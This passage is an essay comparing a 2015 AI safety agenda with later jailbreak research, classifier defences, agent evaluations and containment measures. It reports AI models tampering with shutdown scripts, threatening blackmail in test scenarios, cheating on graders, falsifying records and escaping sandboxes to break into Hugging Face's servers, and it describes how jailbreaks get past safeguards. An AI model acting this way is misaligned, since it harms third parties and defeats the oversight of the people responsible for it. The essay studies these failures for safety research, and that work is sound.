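The formula for the best possible result of RLHF, given in the discussion of sycophancy, helps to explain this. If the reward model scores a refusal g points higher than a harmful answer, then:

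new odds of refusal = old odds × e^(g/β)

Suppose g is 1 and the penalty weight β is 0.2, so that training multiplies the odds of refusal by e⁵, or 148. If the starting model would refuse a plainly worded request with odds of 1 to 10, the trained model refuses it 94% of the time. If another wording lowers the starting odds to 1 in 10,000, the trained model refuses only 1.5% of the time. These numbers are invented, and real reward models do not give every wording the same g. But the penalty that keeps a model close to its starting point also preserves some of the starting model's tendency to continue harmful text. Wei and colleagues made the same point about the objective OpenAI used.

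The other cause is that safety training covers far fewer situations than pretraining. A model learns from pretraining to understand requests in many languages, styles and formats, but its developers can include only some of these in the examples that train it to refuse. So it may understand an unusual request well enough to answer it but not recognise that it should refuse.

Wei and colleagues tested 30 jailbreak methods, including a control that left the request unchanged, on 32 harmful requests from OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety tests. They counted any answer that was on topic, without checking whether it was correct. GPT-4 answered 3% of the unchanged requests, and Claude 1.3 answered none. The best single method raised this to 94% for GPT-4, and another raised it to 84% for Claude. An attacker who could try a different method whenever one failed got answers to all 32 requests from both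 models. On 317 further requests, an attacker limited to the three best methods got answers 96% of the time from GPT-4 and 99% from Claude.

To test the first cause, they altered two of the attacks to remove the conflict. The success rates on GPT-4 fell from 22% to 6% and from 25% to zero. This supports their explanation, although they could not inspect how either company had trained its model.

Training against known attacks helped only with those attacks. Claude 1.3 resisted every jailbreak based on role play, and even refused a harmless request presented that way, but other methods still worked. Making models more capable did not solve the problem either. Some complicated attacks failed on GPT-3.5 Turbo because it could not interpret them, but worked on GPT-4, which could. The UK AI Security Institute later found almost no correlation between capability and resistance to attack (R² = 0.097).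 The effort a developer put into its defences mattered more.

### Adversarial examples

Researchers knew before 2015 that someone could fool a neural network without breaking any code. In December 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that making changes to a picture that were too small for a person to notice could cause an image classifier to give a wrong answer with confidence. In one case, it classified a school bus as an ostrich. These altered inputs are called adversarial examples.

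Ian Goodfellow and colleagues offered a simple explanation in December 2014, about two weeks before the Puerto Rico conference. Suppose a classifier multiplies each number xᵢ in an image by a weight wᵢ and adds up the results. If an attacker moves every number by a small amount ε in whichever direction lowers the total, the score falls by:

ε × Σ |wᵢ|

A small colour image has about 150,000 numbers. If the weights have an average size of 0.01 and ε is 0.004, roughly one step in a pixel's brightness, the score falls by 0.004 × 0.01 × 150,000 = 6. That is enough to take a classifier from 95% sure of the right answer to less than 5%. Each change is invisible, but their effects add up because they all push the score the same way. Real networks are more complicated than this sum, but they often behave like it when the input changes only slightly.

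Wei and colleagues point out that jailbreaks differ from most adversarial examples, which make a model give a wrong answer. A jailbreak gets the model to use an ability it has, people can usually read it, and the same one may work with many different requests. But both exploit the gap between what developers meant a network to learn and what it learned.

Russell and colleagues do not mention adversarial examples, although Ilya Sutskever, who co-wrote the 2013 paper on them, signed the open letter. The survey has one relevant question, about how deep learning "discontinuity/instability" could affect systems trained by reinforcement learning. The source cited there may be the 2013 paper, since it is listed alphabetically between Sullins and Taylor, where its first author, Szegedy, would appear. The survey also suggests a remedy, which is to require an agent to have "at least two distinct perspectives"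 before deciding what it is looking at.

Adversarial examples are therefore survey-only by the standard set out earlier. The survey raises the weakness behind jailbreaks but ties it to the wrong kind of system. A researcher who took up its question would probably have studied a robot that misreads its surroundings, not a chatbot that a user talks into giving dangerous advice. The agenda's question about how learned concepts carry over to new contexts is closer to the second cause of failed refusals. But that question is listed under long-term validity and does not involve an attacker, so nobody working on the agenda's security problems would have had a reason to take it up.

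### Classifiers around the model

Since refusals fail, developers have added separate models that check what goes into a language model and what comes out. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes how Anthropic built such a system. Its researchers listed permitted and forbidden kinds of content, allowing explanations of school chemistry, for example, but not of how to purify restricted chemicals. A language model then wrote thousands of examples of both kinds, and the researchers varied these by translating and rewording them and adding known jailbreaks. They trained one classifier to screen requests and another to score an answer as the protected model writes it, so that the system can stop a harmful answer partway through.

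Anthropic aimed to prevent universal jailbreaks, which work on most of the dangerous questions in a field. Making a weapon takes many steps, and a novice can't tell whether advice on any of them is right, so one lucky answer is of limited use. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype protected by a classifier and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Participants spent over 3,000 hours on it, and nobody got the prototype to answer all ten test questions in even half the detail an unprotected model would give. One tester seemed to have succeeded, but only because a programming error let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had flagged the response. The ordinary software security the agenda recommends was therefore still necessary, though it wasn't enough.

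The prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical. A later version blocked over 95% of jailbreak attempts in an automated test, compared with 14% for the model alone. It increased refusals on Anthropic's real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computation required by 23.7%.

Further testing exposed a weakness in this design. Each classifier saw only one side of the conversation, but some exchanges look harmful only when read as a whole. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, compared this design with three replacements. They counted a flaw as high-risk if one attack got detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions.

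| System | High-risk flaws | Test queries | Flaws per million queries | Computing cost | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 2 | 226,000 | 8.9 | 150 | 0.038% |
| A cheap classifier, then a better one | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| A probe, then a classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

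The probe in the last system is a simple formula applied to activations that the language model has already computed. For a model with 27 billion parameters, it needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier. It sends about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage, which averages the probe's score with a classifier's. The two tend to make different mistakes, so the combination is more reliable than either alone. This is close to the survey's suggestion of two distinct perspectives, although the survey was discussing how agents perceive the world.

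The cost saving is clear, but the security improvement is less certain. At the first system's rate, 198,000 queries would turn up 3.7 flaws on average, with a 12% chance of finding one or none. The questions and rewards also differed between rounds of testing. Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the last system without finding a universal jailbreak. They hadn't found one for the third system either, but experts outside the programme later did, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

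A successful jailbreak can also make the model less useful to the attacker. Cunningham and colleagues disguised a set of difficult science questions with two techniques of the kind attackers used. Claude Opus 4's score fell from 74% to 32% with one and to 49% with the other. They warn that attackers could probably find disguises that reduce the model's performance less.

### The cost of refusing too much

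At a refusal rate of 0.05%, a service that handled 100 million exchanges a day would block 50,000 of them. The rate can be kept low for chemical weapons because most people don't need advice about them. Cybersecurity is harder because defenders and attackers ask for many of the same things. Anthropic wrote in 2026 that the classifiers for its model Claude Fable 5 deliberately block many harmless requests as a "safety margin", and that this margin was larger than for earlier models. Bansal writes in *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Ships Tiered Cyber Safeguards* that the system passed flagged requests to a weaker model, which happened in less than 5% of cases.

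Anthropic notes that whether some of this work is legitimate depends on who is doing it and with what authorisation. It therefore offers the same model in two versions, one with strict safeguards for general use and another, called Mythos, for approved users. The agenda's phrase "unauthorized parties" fits this arrangement much better than it fits a chatbot that treats every user alike. Developers have partly turned a problem of learned behaviour back into one of access control, which security engineers understand well.

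Better training can also reduce the trade-off. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also found that Astra refused fewer harmless requests. It still expected the safeguards around Astra to interrupt some legitimate work, including work by defenders.

### What outside testers found

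By December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. For one leading model, an expert took 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known method for getting answers about biological misuse. For another, released six months later, an expert had to invent a new method, which took over 7 hours. Protection was much weaker outside biology, and basic jailbreaks still worked on some recent models. In February 2026 the institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks even for the best-defended systems.

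Later models were harder to jailbreak, but not secure. In *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, Hall (2026) counted how many jailbreaks already known to a bug-bounty firm still worked on new Anthropic models. The number fell from 130 for Claude Opus 4.7 to 91 for Opus 4.8 and 11 for Fable 5, though the firm lost access to Fable 5 before it finished testing.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research non-profit FAR.AI, estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak by automatically recombining known techniques. In July 2026, its testers ran the same attacks on four models. They broke Grok 4.5 for $58 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300, but found nothing that worked on Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. For those two models, they estimated that an attacker would need to spend more than $14,000.

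GPT-5.6 Sol's result shows how much a test's outcome depends on who is attacking. Penligent's *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, a security vendor's summary of OpenAI's system card, reports that the UK institute found universal cybersecurity jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI blocked the specific attacks the institute reported. FAR.AI describes its own test as a floor, and a model that passes it can still be vulnerable to an expert with a new idea.

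### Do defenders have the advantage?

Russell and colleagues were unsure whether AI would make security easier or harder in the long run, but added that "from a cryptographic perspective" the conflict with attackers seemed to favour defenders. Defenders do have a very large advantage in cryptography, because each bit added to a secret key doubles the number of keys an attacker must try but adds almost no work for the defender. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values.

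Model safeguards have no comparable advantage. An attacker doesn't have to guess a secret key, and harmful requests have no exact definition, so a designer can't prove that the system always blocks them. The improvement from 10 minutes to 7 hours is a factor of about 40, which a cryptographer could get by adding six bits to a key. So far expert attackers have usually succeeded, although the best developers have made them work much harder.

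For ordinary software the answer is less clear. OpenAI reports that Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. A defender with the same model could find those flaws first. Anthropic argues that finding and responsibly disclosing flaws helps defenders more than attackers, and says the US government agrees. But it acknowledges that attackers can sometimes work out an attack from a published patch, so the defenders' advantage depends on how quickly people install the patch. Unlike a jailbreak, a software flaw can be fixed permanently once it is found.

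Even strong safeguards protect only the models that have them, so an attacker can choose the least protected model that is capable enough. Building a model with a given ability also tends to get cheaper, so more developers will eventually be able to offer a dangerous ability without strong safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute therefore describes safeguards as a way to gain time for governments and companies to prepare before an ability becomes cheap and widely available.

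## Agents built from language models

A language model agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop, with tools such as a browser or a command line, to carry out a task. A person still has to act on the text that a jailbroken chatbot produces, but an agent can act on its own text. Russell and colleagues expected agents and devoted most of their agenda to them, but they did not expect anyone to make one by taking a network trained to predict text, connecting its output to a computer, and typing in what it should do.

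### One task, step by step

Suppose a letting agency's billing program charges a tenant £20 for paying three weeks late, when the lease says £20 a week. The owner types: "Late fees are wrong for tenants who are more than a week late. Find the fault and fix it." The agent then works in a cycle:

1. Read. A controlling program, which engineers call a scaffold, gives the model a text containing the request, some standing instructions and a description of each tool.
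2. Reason. The model writes a few sentences about what to try. The program may be ignoring the number of weeks, so it should look at the file that calculates fees.
3. Call a tool. The model writes a command to open that file, in a format the scaffold recognises, and the scaffold runs the command.
4. Read the result. The scaffold adds the file's contents to the end of the text and gives the whole text back to the model.

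On later passes the model might correct a line and run the program's tests. The cycle ends when the model writes a final reply or uses up its budget. If hₜ is the text after t passes, aₜ is what the model writes next and oₜ is the tool's output, then:

aₜ ~ P(a | hₜ) and hₜ₊₁ = hₜ + aₜ + oₜ

The symbol ~ means the model picks aₜ according to the probabilities P, and the plus signs join pieces of text end to end. The network learned to compute probabilities of this kind in pretraining, although later training has changed their values.

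| Part of the 2015 agent | Where it is in a language model agent |
|---|---|
| State estimate | The text so far, and whatever the network works out from it |
| Predictive model | Somewhere in the network, mixed with everything else it learned |
| Utility function | No separate part; the request and the habits from training do its job |
| Policy | The network's probabilities for the next token |
| Learning element | Training, which is usually over before the task begins; during the task only the text grows |

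The 2015 agenda describes an agent that compares the expected utilities of its possible actions. A language model agent may write out some options and weigh them, but nothing in its design requires it to. Its goal is also unusually easy to change, because it is a sentence that anyone can retype, but nobody can directly edit how the network interprets that sentence. If a building's owner asks the agent to work on a billing program, a good model will assume that it should leave the tenants' records alone, even if the owner didn't mention them. The model could also make the program pass its tests by rewriting the tests. And because the model receives the request and the tools' output as one text, a web page that the agent reads can contain a prompt injection, which is text that the model may follow as if it were part of the request.

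### From WebGPT to coding agents

OpenAI built an early agent, WebGPT, in 2021. Its researchers gave GPT-3 a text-only browser in which it could search, follow links and save quotations, then trained it on recordings of people using the browser and on comparisons between answers. People preferred the best version's answers to the human demonstrators' answers 56% of the time. The researchers noted that following links can have side effects. They thought GPT-3 was nowhere near capable of exploiting them, but expected the risk to grow as models became more capable.

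ReAct, published by researchers at Princeton and Google in October 2022, needed no special training. The researchers put one or two worked examples in the prompt, showing a thought, an action and the result in turn, and PaLM continued the pattern. In a text game about household chores, the best ReAct prompt completed 71% of tasks, compared with 45% for a prompt with actions but no written thoughts. Writing down a plan apparently helped the model keep track of what it had done and what came next.

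In March 2023 a programmer released AutoGPT, which ran GPT-4 in a loop towards any goal a user typed. It often repeated the same steps without making progress. Later that year, researchers tested models on real bugs in open-source software, and the best model fixed about 2% of them. By mid-2025 the leading models fixed over 70% on a checked subset of the same test. Better pretrained models account for part of the gain. Developers had also begun to train models by reinforcement learning on whole tasks with tools, rewarding them when a program confirmed that the task was done.

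Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, both released in 2025, turned language models into products that edit files and run commands on a programmer's computer. By the summer of 2026, OpenAI could launch tens of thousands of agents at once on a single experiment, many of them running for days.

### How much work agents can finish

METR, a non-profit that studies the abilities and risks of AI systems, measures agents by the length of the tasks they can complete. Its researchers time skilled people on a task, run agents on it, and fit a curve relating an agent's chance of success to the time people need. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. The curve has this form:

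P(success) = sigmoid(β × log₂(h / t))

Here t is the time a person needs to complete the task, h is the agent's horizon, and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With an invented β of 0.6, an agent with a horizon of 110 minutes would succeed at 80% of 22-minute tasks, 65% of 55-minute tasks and 14% of 15-hour tasks.

METR's paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) gives OpenAI's o3 a time horizon of about 110 minutes, and reports that the horizon of the best models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. At that rate, the horizon would have reached about six and a half hours by May 2026. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the tasks were by then too easy to give reliable figures above 16 hours. METR added this warning when it published its measurement of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Epoch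 AI found that growth had sped up on three of four measures of capability, including the time horizon, and linked this to reasoning models.

A 16-hour horizon describes the difficulty of a task, not how long an agent works alone. Agents usually finish several times faster than people. An agent's chance of success also varies among tasks of the same length, so it does not have an even chance on every task at its horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

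METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs. Nearly all involve software, a program can grade the result, and the human times come from people new to the project. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, gives agents real freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent at the time met that standard on 2.5% of projects. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reports 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The best score has risen sixteenfold in about a year, though agents still fail at most of these projects.

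### Why an agent might avoid shutdown

Russell and colleagues argue that an agent that picks the best actions for completing its task has a reason to avoid shutdown, even if it has no wish to survive. Suppose a finished task has a utility of 100, an unfinished one has a utility of 0, and there is a 20% chance that somebody will switch the agent off before it finishes. If disabling the switch reduces utility by 1, the expected utility is 99 when the agent disables it and 80 when it doesn't.

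- Leave the switch alone: 0.8 × 100 = 80
- Disable the switch: 100 − 1 = 99

The agent disables the switch, and the same reasoning applies to resources. If a borrowed password would raise the chance of finishing from 80% to 90%, the agent has a reason to use it, whatever the task is. Russell and colleagues list information, safety from disruption and freedom of action as useful for many different goals. Researchers call these instrumental subgoals because an agent pursues them as means to something else.

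The agenda suggests designing a utility function that makes an agent "corrigible", meaning that it does not resist correction or shutdown. One proposal from the time compensates the agent for being switched off. If shutdown also scores 100, leaving the switch alone is worth 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 100, which is more than the 99 for disabling it. But if shutdown scored 120, the agent would do best by getting itself switched off. Even with the right compensation, the agent has no reason to keep the switch working.

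Russell and colleagues also proposed limiting the scope of an agent's goals, studying how much the agent should discount the distant future, and experimenting on "simple systems that display these subgoals". Such experiments turned out to be easy to run on language models.

### Shutdown and blackmail experiments

In 2025 Palisade Research, a non-profit, gave models a series of maths problems to solve with a command line. Partway through, the models received a warning that the computer would shut down when they requested another problem. OpenAI's o3 tampered with the shutdown program in 79 of 100 runs. When instructed to allow the shutdown, it still tampered with the program in 7 of 100 runs.

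Researchers at Google DeepMind repeated the experiment and read the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Pro. They concluded that the model was trying to finish the problems, which it treated as its main task, and had no separate aim of preserving itself. When they told the models that allowing shutdown took priority over the problems, the models, including o3, stopped tampering. In a later paper, Palisade found that some models, including Grok 4 and GPT-5, still sometimes interfered with shutdown after being explicitly told not to.

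Google DeepMind's explanation is a good objection to headlines about machines that want to live, but it is close to what the agenda predicted. Russell and colleagues had derived shutdown avoidance from the pursuit of a task, but they had not foreseen how it would be fixed. In the example above, an engineer would have to choose a number for shutdown and work out its side effects. The DeepMind researchers instead added a sentence, which worked because the models could understand it.

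Anthropic tested 16 models in a more elaborate scenario in June 2025. A model managed email for an invented company and found messages showing that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace the model that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash threatened to expose him in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80%. Instructions against such behaviour reduced it but did not end it.

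Critics pointed out that the researchers had given the model a threat, a deadline and a secret, and had closed off most other ways to respond. A network trained on stories might simply continue the scenario the way such stories usually go. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute compared work of this kind to the ape-language studies of the 1970s, in which scientists read too much into striking anecdotes. Anthropic itself said it knew of no such behaviour in real use.

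Role play is a weaker defence for an agent than for a chatbot, because a model with a real email account that plays a blackmailer sends a real threat. Claude Opus 4 also blackmailed more often when it wrote that the situation was real than when it wrote that it was a test, which is evidence against the idea that it was only role-playing. A stronger criticism is that the experiment was designed to produce blackmail, so it can show that a model is capable of blackmail but not how often it would happen in an ordinary office.

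### Cheating on the task

Reward hacking also occurs without fictional scenarios, and researchers have found many cases of it while trying to measure something else. In 2025 METR asked o3 to make a program run faster. In some runs, o3 found the correct answer that the grading program had already computed, returned it, and interfered with the timer. METR asked o3 ten times whether this was what the user wanted, and it answered no every time, so misunderstanding the request was probably not the cause.

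METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes how an AI reviewer detected many cases of cheating by reading GPT-5's reasoning. Cheating increased with task length. According to URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, an automated summary of a METR report, at least 16% of successful runs on tasks of eight hours or more involved cheating, and some agents searched for hidden test cases.

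Reinforcement learning could explain why models use tricks to pass tests. Suppose a model is rewarded whenever the tests pass, and one training task is impossible. Honest attempts at that task never earn a reward. If a trick passes the tests in 5% of attempts, every reward for that task strengthens the trick. Better-designed tasks and checks reduce the problem, but a developer with many thousands of tasks will find it hard to ensure that none is faulty.

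This fits the agenda's warning about manipulated rewards far better than sycophancy does, because these agents go after the marking program itself.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both non-profits, investigate on its premises for six days. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), covers July 7 to 13 in most detail.

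The test was ExploitGym, in which an agent must break into a practice program through a specified flaw and bring back a piece of data as proof. Its developers estimate that between 30% and 40% of the tasks are impossible because the flaw gives no way in. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but they all downloaded software from a shared store, and some agents with impossible tasks discovered they could leave messages there. About 1,200 agents eventually used the store to exchange over 70,000 messages and files. Around 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

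Within hours the agents had worked out how to generate the required data for any task. They could have passed by submitting it, because OpenAI's scoring did not check how an agent had obtained the data. But the agents had read a paper about the test and concluded that a grader would examine the record of their actions. No such check existed, but they spent days trying to deceive the grader they expected. They built easier versions of the practice programs, experimented with falsifying their own records, and looked for information about the grader.

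That search led them to Hugging Face. On July 10 an agent found working login credentials exposed on the internet, and the next day agents took control of some of the company's servers. About 700 agents joined the attack. Most of the leading agents stopped running early on July 12, for reasons the investigators could not determine, and Hugging Face shut out the others on July 13.

The investigators had an AI system read the written reasoning of 100 agents and label the reasons each gave for joining at the busiest time. An agent could give several reasons.

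| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Credentials or shared computing infrastructure | 66 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

About 60 agents were labeled as mainly wanting to understand the scorer, and about 30 as mainly wanting to find solutions or records. Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check these labels closely, but the pattern fits the messages on the board. Many agents were already sure that their task had no legitimate solution, so an answer key would have been of little use to them.

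The agents often wrote that the attack was outside their assignment. One summed up its reasons for continuing: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Ethical doubts occasionally changed what they did. One agent considered emailing the owner of a private dataset from an account it had broken into, and asked the board for permission. Another vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the first agent dropped it. But the investigators found at most six agents that considered alerting a person, and none that actually alerted anyone.

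The agenda's argument about resources describes much of this well. Credentials, internet access and spare computers were useful for many ways of cheating, so agents with different tasks gathered and shared them. The agenda's argument about shutdown fits less well, because many agents risked their own runs to help the group. One group tried to find out whether crashing a practice program would load an easier version. If the attempt failed, the agent that made it would almost certainly fail its task.

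The expected-utility example can account for part of this. Disabling the switch raised the expected score by 19 points for an agent that was otherwise sure to finish. If the agent has only a 1% chance of finishing, a 20% risk of shutdown lowers its expected score by just 0.2 points, which is less than it would lose through the effort of resisting. Several of the agents that gave up their runs had written that they were probably disqualified already. Others had plenty of budget left and wrote about fairness or the good of the collective. An OpenAI researcher noted that training had rewarded collaboration between agents in some situations, which may have contributed, but the investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose. Russell and colleagues, who reasoned about an agent that protects its own ability to continue, did not consider hundreds of copies for which any one run was expendable.

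The investigation established the scale of the attack much better than the motives of individual agents. The roughly 1,300 records were too long for the three investigators to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. It made mistakes and sometimes adopted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing. About 7% of the records contained commands that agents had falsified, although every case the investigators found was a small, obvious test.

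### Pauses and containers

On August 18, 2026, OpenAI announced that it was slowing down development. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the slowdown to the break-in and to early evidence that Astra, an upcoming model, might reach the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reported that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. OpenAI paused again from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

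Towards the end of that pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to document the risks before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning. The proposal is based on the safety case, a structured argument from evidence that industries such as aviation and nuclear power use. OpenAI treats safety cases as a goal, since new abilities make it harder to argue that an AI is safe than that an aircraft is.

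OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, gives more concrete rules. Frontier training now runs without a live internet connection. A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, and OpenAI's strongest models continually test the barriers for weaknesses. After research, a model must pass one review before staff can use it and another before release.

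Russell and colleagues had recommended much of this. They proposed "containers" and wrote that developers would have to defend against attacks from "within" a system as well as from outsiders. They thought anomaly detection and automated searches for exploitable flaws would help. If a container for every kind of AI proved too difficult, they suggested designing an AI and its container together.

The picture of one AI in one box was too simple. OpenAI's agents each had their own sandbox, but the sandboxes were connected by a store of ordinary software packages that the agents needed for their work. Cutting the internet connection closes one way out, but an agent still needs tools to do the tasks its developer wants to train or test it on, and any of those tools could provide another. When there are thousands of agents, one that finds a way out can tell the others.

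How quickly agents can be stopped matters for the same reason. On the evening of July 8, more than 50 agents were using the message board within a few hours of its first message. A system that takes 35 seconds to stop them would be fast enough, provided a person or a monitoring program notices in time to give the order.

### Models that help build their successors

The agenda's long-term section on verification asks how anyone could prove things about systems that "modify, extend, or improve themselves". Imagine an agent that will replace itself with a new version only if it can prove the new version safe. The new version will also act on what it proves, so the old one has to show that those proofs can be trusted. But Gödel's second incompleteness theorem states that a consistent formal system T, if it is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, cannot prove its own consistency:

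T ⊬ Con(T)

An agent that reasons in T therefore cannot prove that a successor reasoning in T will never prove something false. It could approve a successor with weaker rules, since a stronger system can sometimes prove a weaker one consistent. But that successor could approve only a still weaker one, so each generation could prove less than the one before. Russell and colleagues did not know whether researchers could solve this problem.

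AI companies have gone ahead without such proofs. A language model writes code, runs experiments and analyses data for the company's researchers, who train a new network and test it. The model does not rewrite its own parameters and approve the result. According to Kwa (2026), Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Assuming that the code is as good and as concise as before, Kwa, who works at METR, infers that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's output, though some of his colleagues disagree.

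METR spent 11 weeks on a broader study, with access to internal data on Anthropic's models, computing power and staff. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Growth in computing power does not explain the change. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the increase in pace to help from AI.

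The doubling is uncertain. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check the reasoning. But METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

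METR also reviewed Anthropic's August report on the risks of automated research. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

AI systems now help build their successors, but this process is slower than the "intelligence explosion" that the agenda discusses, and people are still involved. They can retrain a bad model or decline to release it. These checks depend on how well people understand the models, and people increasingly use AI to write the code and read the results. The agenda was right to raise the question of how to trust a system that helps build the next one. Its Gödel problem arises for an agent that demands a proof that its successor is safe and cannot count on people to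 correct a bad one. No developer has required such a proof before training a successor.

### What returned, and how

By the standard set out earlier, the agenda misdescribes the language model agent. It correctly anticipates a machine that acts towards a goal, but describes it as having components that language model agents lack. Several of the behaviours it predicted have still occurred. AI systems have manipulated their reward and gathered resources outside scenarios designed to produce those behaviours, and AI has begun to speed up its own development. Resistance to shutdown has so far appeared mainly in staged experiments, and a clearer instruction often removes it.

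The agenda derived these behaviours from an agent maximising a utility function. Instead, they came from networks that had learned from human text how tasks get done, and that developers then rewarded for finishing them. This difference determines which of the 2015 proposals developers can use. They can't write a utility function that makes a language model indifferent to its off switch, because the model has no explicit utility function to write. Developers now use containers, monitoring and experiments on systems that show these subgoals, none of which depends on how the agent works internally.

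## Evaluations in place of proofs

Containers and monitoring limit the damage an agent can do, but Russell and colleagues wanted AI that is robust "in the sense that the benefits are guaranteed". The strongest guarantee in engineering is a mathematical proof, and nobody has one for the behaviour of a large language model. Companies instead decide whether to release a model by running evaluations, which are tests of what it can do or tends to do.

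### Why proofs have no grip on a language model

The theorems described in the agenda show that a system's behaviour will meet certain requirements if its environment satisfies certain assumptions. For a thermostat, the assumptions might be that the heater works and the sensor is accurate to half a degree, and the requirement might be that the room stays between 18 and 22 degrees. All of these can be expressed in numbers, so a proof can connect them. For a chatbot, the assumptions would have to cover anything a person might type, and the requirements would have to define a good answer. OpenAI and Anthropic publish long documents about how their models should behave, but these are in ordinary English, and nobody has turned an instruction like "be honest" into mathematics that a computer could check.

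Even a requirement about numbers is hard to prove for a large network. One method tracks the range of possible values through each step of the calculation. Suppose two inputs, a and b, each lie between 0.4 and 0.6. One step computes y = 2a − b, and the next computes z = y − 2a.

- Given the ranges of a and b, y must lie between 0.2 and 0.8.
- Since 2a lies between 0.8 and 1.2, z must lie between −1.0 and 0.

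This is a valid proof that z is never positive. But algebra shows that z always equals −b, so it lies between −0.6 and −0.4. Because the method ignores that both steps use the same a, its range is already five times too wide after two steps. More careful methods track such connections, but they need far more computing power. In a network with dozens of layers and billions of parameters, either the ranges become too wide to be useful or the calculation takes too long.

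Russell and colleagues hoped to make proofs manageable with a "componentized architecture". An engineer might prove that a car's policy brakes whenever the state estimate shows an obstacle within 20 metres, and separately that the estimate is never wrong by more than 2 metres. Together, these proofs show that the car brakes for every obstacle within 18 metres. Engineers cannot divide a proof about a language model this way, because the model has no separate state estimator and policy.

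The agenda also mentions statistical guarantees for systems that learn, and notes that they require too much data. In the simplest version, training finds a program that makes no mistakes on m examples. The program's error rate on new examples is then below ε, except with probability δ, if:

m ≥ (1/ε) × (ln |H| + ln(1/δ))

|H| is the number of different programs that training could have produced. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters. If each takes up 16 bits, ln |H| is about 1.9 trillion. A guarantee of at most 1% error would need about 194 trillion examples, roughly 650 times the number of tokens GPT-3 read. Researchers have found tighter formulas for some networks, but these guarantees generally assume that new examples resemble the old ones. Someone searching for a jailbreak deliberately chooses examples that don't.

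Testing a finished model takes much less work than proving how it will behave, because the number of tests does not depend on the number of parameters. Testing also does not require understanding how the network works. If a tester picks n situations at random and sees no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. After 3,000 tests without a failure, it is probably below 0.1%. At that rate, a service that handles 100 million exchanges a day could still fail 100,000 times a day. The estimate also applies only to situations like those the tester drew from.

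### Arguments first, experiments second

*A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI* passes on a warning against relying on tests. It cites a 2008 paper in which Yudkowsky argued that the problem of controlling AI changes fundamentally once AI surpasses people. A method that works on a weak system may therefore fail on a strong one. The survey concludes that researchers need "compelling deductive arguments that generalize and are falsifiable", and that "only when these arguments are available does it make sense to try to test" solutions by experiment.

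AI companies did the opposite. They trained models, tested them, and looked for explanations afterwards. The warning is still a good one, because a test of this year's model is weak evidence about a much more capable successor. But waiting for deductive arguments would have had drawbacks too. Researchers discovered emergent misalignment by experiment, for example, and companies were going to release language models whether or not anyone had a theory of them.

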